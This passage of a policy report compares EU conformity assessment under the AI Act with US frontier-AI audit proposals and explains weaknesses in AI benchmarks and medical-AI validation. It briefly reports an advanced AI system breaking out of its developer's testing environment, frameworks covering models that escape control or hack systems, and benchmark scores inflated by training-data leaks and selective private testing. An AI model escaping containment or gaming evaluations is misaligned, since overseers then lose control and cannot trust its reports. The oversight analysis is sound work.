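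These duties let an assessor check the advertised figure. If the X-ray company's instructions claim a sensitivity of 95% and its tests show 80%, it has broken the rules. If it declares 80%, someone still has to decide whether that is "appropriate" for finding collapsed lungs, because the Act gives no number. Unless a standard sets one, the maker decides under internal control and the notified body decides under the other procedure.

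Article 15 also does not require a system to do any good. Hiring software could meet the accuracy duty by predicting very accurately which applicants a manager would choose, without finding better employees than the manager would have found alone. In the terms used for medicines, the Act requires evidence of performance but not of efficacy. Any test of benefit has to come from another law or from whoever pays for the product, such as German insurers in the case of health apps.

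### The X-ray tool under two laws

For the X-ray tool, the other law is the EU's medical device regulation. It puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, and all of these classes require a notified body. The class rises if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. A missed collapsed lung can kill, so the tool could be in the highest class, though its maker might argue for a lower one because the tool only reorders a list that a radiologist will read anyway.

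The tool might also count as a system for emergency patient triage, which is on the Act's own list. If only that listing applied, the company could assess the tool itself. The Omnibus resolves the conflict by requiring the company to follow the procedure in device law.

The two sets of requirements then go into one assessment:

1. The company states the tool's intended purpose, which fixes its class under device law and the accuracy it has to show.
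2. It prepares clinical evidence that the tool is safe and benefits patients, as device law requires.
3. It adds what the AI Act requires, including suitable training data, automatic logs, human oversight and a declared level of accuracy.
4. A notified body examines all of this. It has the same rights to see data and run tests as it would have with the casino system.

The AI Act's additions matter most where the danger comes from how people use the tool. The hospital that let unflagged scans wait until morning trusted the software too much. The Act requires the maker of a high-risk system to supply it in a way that helps users stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, which the Act calls automation bias. A notified body could ask the maker whether the screen makes clear that an unflagged scan may still show a collapsed lung.

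A product does not need outside assessment just because it contains AI. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, which reproduces the legislature's reasons for the changes, explains that some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it follows harmonised standards. The manufacturer keeps that option after adding high-risk AI only if it also follows standards or common specifications that cover all of the AI Act's requirements. Until those exist, it has to pay for an outside assessment.

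### What the Omnibus decided about medical devices

MedTech Europe, the device makers' trade association, has campaigned for device law alone to govern AI in devices. The AI Act already treats some products in a similar way. The laws in Section A of its Annex I apply alongside the Act's requirements, while those in Section B largely replace them and are supposed to adopt similar requirements.

This question helped delay the Omnibus. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that negotiators had hoped to agree in late April 2026 but still disagreed about Annex I. They eventually moved only machinery to Section B. The forklift whose brake fails to recognise a worker now comes mainly under machinery law, and the Commission must add to that law AI requirements that apply by 2 August 2028.

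Medical devices stayed in Section A, so the X-ray tool still has to satisfy both laws. But the Omnibus gives the Commission until 2 August 2027 to identify AI Act requirements it can limit because a product law already gives equal or better protection. For example, the Commission might decide that the risk management rules in device law are enough. It cannot lower the overall level of protection.

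The Commission's separate proposal to reform device law, published in December 2025, would go further and move medical devices to Section B as well. The company would then have one main law to follow. Patients would be no worse off if device law adopted equivalent rules on data, logging and automation bias, but they would lose those protections during any delay.

### The shortage that forced a delay

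The high-risk rules for listed uses were due to apply on 2 August 2026, and those for regulated products a year later. The Omnibus moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. As reasons for the delay, the recitals cite late standards and the slow creation of national authorities, which had made compliance more expensive than the legislature expected.

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities, but *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most were behind schedule a week before the deadline. That September, Kroet (2025) reported in *Ireland appoints 15 authorities to check on businesses’ AI Act compliance* that Ireland was among the few states ready to enforce the rules. The Commission had not yet published a full list of national authorities.

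A state without a notifying authority cannot designate any notified bodies. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports that this was delaying certifiers that want to assess AI in medical devices. The Act requires the Commission to keep a public list of the bodies designated under it and what each may assess. That list, rather than the number of authorities, will show how many certifiers the X-ray company can choose from.

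To avoid a gap in assessment, the Omnibus lets certifiers already notified under device law and similar laws assess high-risk AI in products covered by those laws before receiving an AI Act designation. Their existing notification must show that they meet the Act's main rules on independence and competence. About 50 certifiers held a device designation in 2025. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) examines more generally how the assigned procedure affects the requirements an assessor must meet.

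These certifiers must apply for an AI Act designation by 28 January 2028, about six months before the rules for AI in products take effect. According to the recitals, their temporary power lasts 18 months from July 2026, so it would end around that deadline. The article sets the deadline for applying but does not cover certifiers that applied on time and are still waiting for a decision. If they have to stop certifying, their temporary power will have expired before companies needed it.

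Late standards also worsen the shortage of certifiers. A company that sells emotion-recognition software can assess itself only if it follows harmonised standards or common specifications. If neither exists in December 2027, every maker of a new biometric system will need a notified body or a public authority to assess it. The new dates are fixed and will apply even if the standards aren't ready.

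The delay also lets some systems avoid assessment for years. If the X-ray company sells its first copy before 2 August 2028, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the Act's high-risk rules until it significantly changes the design. The company therefore has a reason to launch early and put off improvements. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

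Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the EU has gained time without fixing this. BEUC, which represents European consumer groups, complains instead that the Act leaves too much to self-assessment. The TIC Council, the trade body for testing and certification companies, has also called for more outside assessment, which would bring its members more business.

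Raposo's criticism is fair about the dates, since postponing a requirement does not make it easier to meet. But the shortage of notified bodies is also a problem for BEUC's position. If the EU required outside assessment for hiring, credit and benefits software now, the makers of that software would have to wait for the same few notified bodies as medical device makers. The EU could instead add one use at a time, starting with benefits software, as more notified bodies gain the right codes.

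## Private verifiers for frontier AI in the United States

The American measures of 2026 mostly apply to companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, a smaller group than the EU's AI Act covers. All the measures rely on private verifiers to check how these companies manage risk, but they differ on whether a company must hire a verifier and what happens after a bad report.

Illinois's SB 315 makes audits mandatory. California's SB 813, which became law on 9 September 2026, keeps them voluntary and has a state agency designate qualified auditors as independent verification organizations (IVOs). Connecticut opted for an IVO pilot, and Virginia opted for a study, which is due on 1 November. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would require a yearly audit of large developers and a more demanding assessment of the very largest. In an accord signed with President Trump on 29 September,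 six companies promised to hire outside auditors.

| Measure | Who sets the standard | Who picks and pays the verifier | What the verifier assesses | Who sees the report | What follows in law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | A state agency sets criteria for IVOs, which propose their own methods | The company, if it wants an audit | Internal controls that the company needs to comply with state law | The company, with no duty to publish | A court can consider the audit as evidence |
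| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | The developer, within federal minimum requirements | The developer | Whether the developer followed its own safety framework | The developer, then officials and the public, with redactions | The government can seek penalties if the developer broke its framework |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment | Congress defines acceptable mitigation, and each IVO proposes methods for federal approval | The developer, from among the licensed IVOs | Whether the framework and the precautions are adequate | The Commerce Department and the developer together, then the public, with redactions | The developer must respond, and the Commerce Secretary can act on an imminent catastrophic risk |
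| White House accord | The company | The company | Whether the company's internal controls work | A committee of the company's board | Nothing |

In all four arrangements the company chooses its own verifier. None follows the EU's rule for certain systems built on a company's own general-purpose model, under which the European Commission assigns the work. The arrangements differ most in who gets the report. Under the accord, a company could keep a bad report to itself. An IVO licensed under the FRONTIER Act would have to send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not withhold it, although the two might already have argued over a draft.

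### How California's liability shield disappeared

In 2025 legislators replaced the text of SB 813, a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep their clients' records, with a plan for certifying AI. The plan shrank over successive versions, which CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces.

Under the first version proposed for AI, California's Attorney General would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for renewable three-year terms. These bodies would have certified AI models and applications, and withdrawn certification from any that stopped meeting their requirements. Each body would have needed a plan for dealing with risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that escape their developer's control.

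A certificate would have given the developer an affirmative defence, which lets a defendant escape liability even if the other side proves its case. In the earlier example of a criminal who attacks a hospital with a certified model, the developer could have defeated the hospital's claim by showing that the model was certified at the time.

The next version weakened this to a presumption of reasonable care, which the hospital could have rebutted. A later version dropped the presumption and renamed the private bodies IVOs.

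Under the law as enacted, the fact that someone performed an audit to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. The developer can cite its audit, and the court decides how much weight to give it. The clause does not mention the audit's result, so a developer might try to rely on an audit that went badly, though the plaintiff's lawyers would presumably ask to see the report.

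This gives developers much less reason to take part. If audit evidence reduces $20 million in expected claims by only a tenth, a developer that pays $5 million a year for certification loses money by joining. It can stay out, because SB 813 expressly does not require any company to hire an IVO or have an audit.

Legislators also dropped a proposed state commission on AI standards and safety, and the final version gives the work to an existing body, the Government Operations Agency. The version with the commission would have taken effect only if another bill, AB 1405, also became law, a condition the final version doesn't include.

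The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements, the criteria for designation, and the procedures for suspending an IVO that hides a conflict of interest or misrepresents its work. It must set up working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts. It must also state on its website that publishing the criteria does not endorse any AI system. Each IVO will report its methods and funding to the agency and the legislature every year, but not its findings about clients.

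California is preparing a list of vetted auditors before it has created much demand for them. The list could still be useful if insurers or large customers start asking for audits, or if a later law requires them.

### Auditing a promise and judging whether it is good enough

The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to publish a frontier AI framework explaining how they test their models for catastrophic risks and what they do about the risks they find. An outsider can then audit compliance, by checking whether a developer followed its framework, or assess adequacy, by checking whether the framework is good enough.

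Suppose a company promises in its framework to test each model for two weeks before release, using 200 questions about making biological weapons. If the model gives useful answers to more than 10, the company will add safeguards before releasing it. A new model gives useful answers to 8, so the company releases it as planned.

A compliance auditor would pass the company after checking that it ran the tests for two weeks, used all 200 questions and counted the answers correctly. Someone judging adequacy would also ask whether two weeks is long enough, whether a determined attacker would phrase the questions differently, and whether 8 useful answers are already too many.

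A compliance audit can also fail the more careful company. A company that promises four weeks of testing and stops after three has broken its framework, even if a rival passes by promising and completing less than three. Developers therefore have a reason to promise less. The FRONTIER Act limits this by having the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for frameworks, but a company would still gain by promising little beyond the minimum.

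Compliance audits are still worth having, because companies do ignore their own procedures and warnings. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, recounts a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored concerns its staff had raised about the security of its models months before the AI platform Hugging Face was hacked. OpenAI now faces a class action over the incident. An auditor who could read internal messages and interview staff might find such a problem without having to decide how much catastrophic risk is acceptable.

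That decision makes adequacy hard to judge. An IVO would have to apply the Act's definition of acceptable mitigation, which weighs a model's expected benefits against its catastrophic risk. It would also have to fill gaps that a compliance auditor can ignore. For example, many frameworks never explain how the company combines several moderate risks. A compliance auditor then has no commitment to check, but an IVO has to consider whether the omission is dangerous.

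### Who would need which check

The U.S. House bill sorts companies by their computing power, revenue and spending. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations). It counts as large if, over the previous three years, it and its affiliates had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a very large developer, those thresholds rise to more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending.

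Every large developer would need a compliance audit each year. The auditor would need relevant experience but not a federal licence, and neither side could have a financial interest in the other. The auditor could see unredacted documents and interview staff, but the developer could make the auditor work on site and restrict note-taking and copying, which would make it harder to support a critical finding if the developer later disputed it.

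The audit report would describe any material departures from the framework and recommend improvements. The developer would have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The bill is unclear about how much of the report officials would see. Under one clause, the developer would send them the redacted report, but under another it would give the Commerce Department an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions.

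A very large developer would need both the compliance audit and a licensed IVO to judge adequacy continually. To get a licence, an IVO would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan explaining its tests, methods and staff qualifications. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would grant the licence only after finding every element of the plan adequate, and could form expert panels on particular risks to advise on licences. An IVO could subcontract specialised work, such as testing for biological risks, but would remain responsible for it.

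The IVO would also examine how the developer uses models internally, which matters because a model can cause harm before its release. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026), Representative Erin Houchin, one of the sponsors, points to an advanced AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week.

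### From an IVO's report to the developer's response

The IVO would decide how often to report, but at least every six months. If it delivered a critical report on 1 March, the next steps would be:

1. On 1 March, the Under Secretary and the developer receive the report together. It lists any weaknesses, the corrections the IVO recommends, and any limits on what the IVO could examine.
2. By 15 March, 14 days later, the developer tells the IVO in writing what it has done or intends to do.
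3. Within seven days of receiving this, so by 22 March at the latest, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
4. By 31 March, 30 days after the report arrived, the developer sends the Under Secretary its framework, a summary of the findings and the IVO's opinion. By the same date it publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

Because developers update models often, a report could soon be out of date. If the IVO decided that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to send a supplementary report to the Under Secretary and the developer. The developer would then have seven days to answer and the IVO another seven to give its opinion. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a serious incident or a major change to a model.

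If officials thought the developer had redacted too much of the published report, the Under Secretary could read the full version and decide whether the redactions were justified. Outsiders would have no similar right, and the bill exempts reports held by the Commerce Department from freedom-of-information requests.

The developer would have to respond to the IVO but not necessarily follow its advice. The bill allows penalties of up to $1 million a day if a very large developer fails to hire an IVO, denies it access, skips the required responses or misstates what it has done. These penalties do not cover rejecting the IVO's advice. The Commerce Department's rules must cover when corrective action becomes mandatory, but the bill sets no specific penalty for breaking those rules.

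A developer could be fined up to $1 million a day for falling short of its own framework, however ambitious, yet face no penalty for following one that its IVO considered inadequate, as long as it met the federal minimum. Congress could correct this by letting the Under Secretary order a developer to carry out an IVO's recommendation, with a right of appeal.

Publicity would still put some pressure on the developer, and so would the possibility of a court seeing the IVO's opinion after an accident. The IVO would have its own reason to record problems, because it could lose its licence if a model it had assessed turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient correction that the developer failed to make.

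### Who could stop a dangerous model

If an IVO concluded that inadequate safeguards posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. Only the Secretary could issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict the model. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary but could decide either way without the Under Secretary's agreement.

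The Secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the danger was too imminent. The developer would then have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to decide the case. A provisional order would last at most 45 days, so if both sides used all their time, the Secretary would have only five days left to issue a final order.

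A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it by making a new finding each time. A federal court in Washington could overturn the order if it was arbitrary or unlawful. Disobeying an emergency order could cost a company up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully disobeyed one could go to prison for up to ten years.

This is a sensible division of labour, since private experts look for the danger and a public official who answers to the president and the courts decides whether to issue an order. Its weakness is timing, because no one has to approve a model before release. A developer could launch one the day after an IVO's report and wait almost six months for the next, which is a large part of a typical model's time in use. An order would also come too late if the developer had already published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, because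 other people would already have copies even though the developer would have to comply.

The bill would also make emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. When the administration used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models earlier in 2026, the company had no statutory hearing of this kind available. Under the bill, a developer could ask a court to block such a restriction if officials had imposed it in substantial part because of an imminent catastrophe. Officials might still avoid this limit by giving a different reason, such as ordinary trade policy.

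### State laws and the bill's prospects

The sponsors want one national standard, so the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. An audit mandate such as Illinois's clearly falls in one of these areas, but the bill doesn't say whether a duty already in force counts as "new". That ambiguity would probably lead to lawsuits.

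SB 813 should be safer because it doesn't require developers to do anything. California could keep designating IVOs even if the federal government licensed a separate set of bodies also called IVOs. States would also keep their power to regulate how businesses use AI, protect children and decide what their own agencies buy. A state attorney general who opted in could receive the federal reports and sue developers that broke the reporting rules.

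Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the bill, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026, according to the House of Representatives' record. The House sent it to the committees on energy and commerce and on science the same day, and the record lists no vote. At the end of September, Duball described Congress as at an impasse over AI and reported that Trump still opposed federal legislation. If the bill has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next one.

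Even after a quick vote, the first report would take at least two years if everyone used the time allowed. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the rules for IVOs. The very large developers would then have a year from the date the department first licensed an IVO able to take on work, and the report could come six months after that.

### The computing threshold

The 10^26 threshold is already too high to cover many of the models the bill is meant for. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less compute than this. He attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, which let developers get more out of each operation.

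The bill could still apply to Anthropic. A company becomes a frontier developer once it starts training a single model above the threshold, and Kaplan's statement does not rule one out. But most of the duties apply only to frontier models. The developer's framework has to cover its frontier models, the IVO assesses the risks from those models, and the Secretary can suspend only those and certain models derived from them. A Claude model below the threshold could therefore fall outside the assessment even if it were among the most capable in the world.

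The bill's method of counting operations leaves another gap. It adds fine-tuning and other later training to the original training run, so a developer could not evade the threshold by splitting training into stages. But it does not mention the computing used to prepare training data. Suppose a company uses a large model, trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, to generate training data for a smaller one trained with 5 × 10^25. The smaller model could learn many of the same skills, including dangerous ones. The IVO would examine the large model, which only the company's staff use, but not the small one sold to the public.

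The bill tells the Under Secretary to review the threshold at least every two years and to consider improvements in algorithms and hardware, but it only allows the threshold to be raised. Raising it makes sense if computing gets cheaper and harmless models start to cross the line, but is the wrong response to Kaplan's observation that capable models now need less computing. If a given ability takes 2 × 10^26 operations this year and efficiency improves fourfold, a model with the same ability will take 5 × 10^25 next year and the law will no longer cover it, even though it is just as dangerous.

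One advantage of a threshold based on computing is that a company can estimate how much it will use before training starts. It can measure a model's abilities only by testing the model, and those tests are part of what an outsider is supposed to check. Kaplan also considers computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so it still helps show which companies are at the frontier, even if it no longer identifies their most capable models.

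Congress could therefore keep the threshold for companies and drop the one for individual models. The bill's revenue and spending tests already identify the largest developers. Congress could apply the duties to any of their general-purpose models that is at least as capable as a model already covered, regardless of how much computing it took. At a minimum, the Under Secretary should be able to lower the model threshold as well as raise it.

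### The White House accord

With no federal law in place, the companies' main national commitment is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", an accord of 29 September. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the signatories as Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns the AI company xAI.

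The document is under 400 words long and makes four substantive points, according to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). The companies promise "robust internal controls" in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and promise to ensure that their models do not hack other systems "in unintended ways". They will work with an "independent external auditor", who will assess whether the controls are working, and each company will set up a board committee to review the internal and external auditors' reports.

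Testing whether a company's controls work is more useful than checking whether it followed its written procedures. If a company says its software detects a model trying to break into another system, the auditor could stage attempts and count how many the software detects. But each company chooses its own controls, so an auditor could confirm that they all work and never consider a danger that none of them addresses.

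Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it. The accord says "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord a start. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that only strong legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies would reduce the risks.

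The original text contained no dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies agreed on dates at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, and that the White House published them on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

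These dates make the accord more concrete, but their order is odd because the auditors will arrive up to a month before the minimum standards have to exist. They could spend that time learning how the company works, but if they helped to write the standards, they would later be auditing their own advice. As Stan points out, the auditors also have no date by which they must finish. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, meet the deadline and not receive a report for years.

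The accord still provides a small test of private verification before any federal law requires it. If the six companies hire technically skilled auditors and publish what they find, Congress will learn what such audits cost, how much access they need and how many firms can do them. It will learn very little if the reports stay with the boards. The first things to check in January are whom the companies have hired and whether the contracts allow the auditors to publish anything.

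### Safety management without performance

None of the measures with a published text would certify that a model does its job well. SB 813 came closest, because in an earlier version an audit would have assessed whether an AI system met the minimum "safety, efficacy, reliability, or security requirements" in state law. A late amendment replaced this with an assessment of the company's internal controls, which makes the audit much more like the ISO certificate for AI management than like a product test.

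The FRONTIER Act would make developers publish a report on each new frontier model, including the languages it supports, its intended use and the results of catastrophic-risk assessments. The report would not have to state the model's accuracy. An IVO would consider the model's benefits only to decide whether they outweighed a possible catastrophe. It would have no duty to check whether the model summarises contracts or medical notes as well as the developer advertises.

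Even deadly errors could fall outside the assessment. Suppose a frontier model sometimes leaves allergies out of patient summaries, and one patient dies as a result at each of 200 hospitals. The total is four times the bill's figure of 50 deaths or serious injuries, but that figure applies to a single incident, and these are 200 separate ones. The deaths also involve no weapon, crime committed by the model or loss of control, and the definition requires at least one of these. The developer could have a favourable report from its IVO throughout, and the hospitals would still need someone else to test the summaries.

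## Checking claims about what an AI product can do

A hospital choosing a model to summarise patients' notes will find plenty of performance figures, most of them from private companies. These figures usually come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A benchmark score is a test result rather than a certificate, because nobody states that the model meets a requirement. But buyers often treat scores as certificates, and *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes scores as an important lever for marketing.

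### Who runs the tests

Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, tries to test leading models within 24 hours of their release. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking* explains that the company's main index averages nine benchmarks, with equal weight for office work, coding, science and general knowledge. The company states in *Access the world's leading insights on AI* that AI providers cannot pay for results, changes to its method or a listing. It earns money from subscriptions and custom benchmarking.

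Independent tests can correct a developer's advertising. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model the most intelligent in the world. But LeMagIT's *GPT-6 Astra : les évaluateurs indépendants tempèrent les affirmations d’OpenAI* (2026) reported in September that the testers Artificial Analysis and Vals AI had found no major advance. The model was strong at programming and made up fewer facts, but its price had risen by 83%. Buyers deciding whether to pay more could not have learned this from OpenAI's announcement.

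Some companies run benchmarks that rank their own products. Cognition, for example, trains coding models and ranks them against competitors' models on its FrontierCode benchmark. According to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), more than 20 open-source developers each spent over 40 hours per task writing realistic tasks from projects they maintain. The benchmark grades models on whether a maintainer would accept their changes. For example, if the instructions mention a bug in one place and the same bug exists in another, a thorough model should fix both. This grading is closer to what an employer wants than a test that only checks whether the code runs.

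The results do not look rigged. Among the eight models Cognition compared, its own model, SWE-2, fell from third on the previous version of the test (50.0%) to sixth on the new one (23.9%). Artificial Analysis (2026) also ran the new test with its own software and scored the top two models at 46% and 42%, close to the 45.5% and 42.8% that Cognition had published.

Rerunning FrontierCode cannot show whether Cognition chose tasks that suit its own way of building software. The choice of tasks also affects Artificial Analysis's index, since FrontierCode makes up 15% of it. In *FrontierCode 1.1*, Epoch AI, a research group that reviews benchmarks, labels the earlier version of the benchmark "Not enough info".

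### What a test of guessing revealed

An accuracy figure doesn't show how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. Artificial Analysis (2025) points out that a test rewards guessing if it gives credit for right answers and no penalty for wrong ones. Its AA-Omniscience benchmark therefore subtracts points for wrong answers. It also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined.

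The rate varied widely among the leading models in autumn 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put it at 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put it at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

The published scores make it possible to estimate what each model would do with 1,000 of these questions:

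| Model | Right answers | Wrong answers | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | About 650 | About 175 | About 175 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 580 | About 45 | About 375 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 480 | About 20 | About 500 |

A buyer who looked only at accuracy would choose Claude Opus 5.5, which gives about 70 more right answers than Gemini 4 Carbon but also about 130 more wrong ones. That trade-off may suit someone collecting ideas but be wrong for a clinic that cannot check each answer. A regulator could not set one pass mark to suit both.

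The rate alone is misleading because a model that declined every question would score a perfect 0%. *All evaluations*, from Artificial Analysis, lists the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. The benchmark also tests what a model can answer without looking anything up, so it cannot show how often a model omits an allergy when summarizing notes that mention it.

Such figures can improve quickly, perhaps because developers respond to them. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra had cut the rate from 92% to 51%. Two months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored higher overall but guessed more often than GPT-6 Astra, so a buyer who upgraded for the overall score would also have got more guessing.

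### How a benchmark wears out

SWE-bench Verified was a standard measure of coding ability for about 18 months. OpenAI published it in August 2024 as a corrected version of an older test, with 500 problems from open-source software. A model reads a description of a bug and writes a fix, which must pass hidden tests. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* advised developers to stop reporting scores on it.

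One reason was that the hidden tests rejected correct fixes. OpenAI asked engineers to review 138 problems that one of its models often failed, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. In one case, the tests required a specific function name that the description never mentioned. The faulty problems make up 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved every other problem and none of these would score about 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%, which left the benchmark little room to measure real progress.

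The other reason was that some of the answers were in the models' training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. When OpenAI tested models from three companies, including its own, all of them could reproduce some of the original fixes or the exact wording of problems.

Finding such leaks is much easier than measuring their effect. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports a check of nine entries on a public ranking of AI agents for three kinds of leak: exposure during training, looking up answers during the test, and flaws in the testing software. The researchers confirmed incidents in four entries and could not rule out any kind of leak in any entry. GPT-4.1 scored 10 points higher on benchmark problems than on matched problems from elsewhere, but with only 100 pairs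 the difference could have been due to chance.

Testers can limit leaks by keeping questions secret, and 60% of Artificial Analysis's index now relies on private questions or answers. Outsiders then have to trust whoever holds them. *IBIB* (2026), written by employees of a company that sells AI systems to businesses, acknowledges that readers cannot disprove results from its private test set. This is a good reason for a public agency, or another body with nothing to sell, to hold the questions for any test that the law relies on.

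Keeping a test secret doesn't stop models from getting too good for it. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped a well-known set of science questions from its index in September because the best models had mastered it, and replaced much of the rest of the index in October. The October change widened the gap between the leading model and the best model with weights released or planned for release from 3 points to 12. If a law required "a score of 50" without naming a version of the index, the requirement would mean something different every few months.

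### Who pays for the exam

FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, shows how a respected tester can damage its credibility. Epoch AI published it in November 2024 without saying that OpenAI had paid for it. Epoch disclosed the funding in December, when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, far above earlier models. OpenAI owned the 300 problems and could see most of the solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know this.

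Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and Epoch withheld the solutions to about 50 of them as a check. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. This does not prove that OpenAI cheated, because the public version was a different model and OpenAI may have used more computing per problem in its own test. But a written agreement, published at the start, would have given people fewer reasons to wonder whether it had.

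OpenAI advertises that GPT-6 Astra scores 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier and reports that the model has helped solve long-standing open problems. Solving an open problem is better evidence of ability than any benchmark score, because no answer existed to be leaked. Makers of hiring software or X-ray tools can't offer such evidence, so their buyers depend much more on honest testing.

Users of the website Chatbot Arena compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the site let a few companies, mainly Meta, Google and Amazon, test several versions privately and publish only the best result. Scores depend partly on luck, so the highest-scoring of ten equally good versions will look better than it is. In the study's simulation, testing ten versions added about 100 points to the highest score. On Arena's scale, a model should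 win about 64% of its contests against a model scored 100 points lower.

The site's operators objected, correctly, that the best of several versions may really be better than the others. But the researchers also entered identical models on the real site and found that submitting several could still raise the top score. Companies that run clinical trials are also tempted to publish only favorable results. In both cases, the remedy is to register every test beforehand and report all the results.

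In the investment research note *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*, Asplund estimates that Arena was earning $100 million a year by June 2026 from selling rankings and analysis to the companies it ranks. Even a fair vote would measure only what users like. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that such rankings reflect how persuasive an answer is to a typical user, rather than how well a model handles long tasks with serious consequences.

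### Why a hospital has to test again

In medical AI, there is the further problem that a result that is correct for one hospital can be wrong for another. Suppose the X-ray tool catches 95% of collapsed lungs and wrongly flags 5% of other patients at every hospital. In a trauma centre where 5% of patients have a collapsed lung, half of its alerts are real. In a hospital where only 1% do, about one alert in six is real, and radiologists may start to ignore them.

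The tool may also have learned the wrong thing. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, 2020) describes software that looked for collapsed lungs. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.94 for patients who had a chest drain and 0.77 for those who did not. A chest drain is a tube that treats a collapsed lung, so the software did best on patients whose doctors had already found the problem. If a hospital tested the tool on old scans full of chest drains, it would get an excellent score that was nearly useless for judging how well the tool finds untreated collapsed lungs.

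The American health-records company Epic sold hundreds of hospitals a tool to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83 on the same scale. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong and colleagues (2021) tested the tool on more than 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found a score of 0.63. The tool missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all patients.

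Many hospitals do not run such checks. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) found that 65% of American hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested a model's accuracy on their own patients and 44% had tested for bias. Richer hospitals were more likely to have run these tests.

### The plan for assurance laboratories

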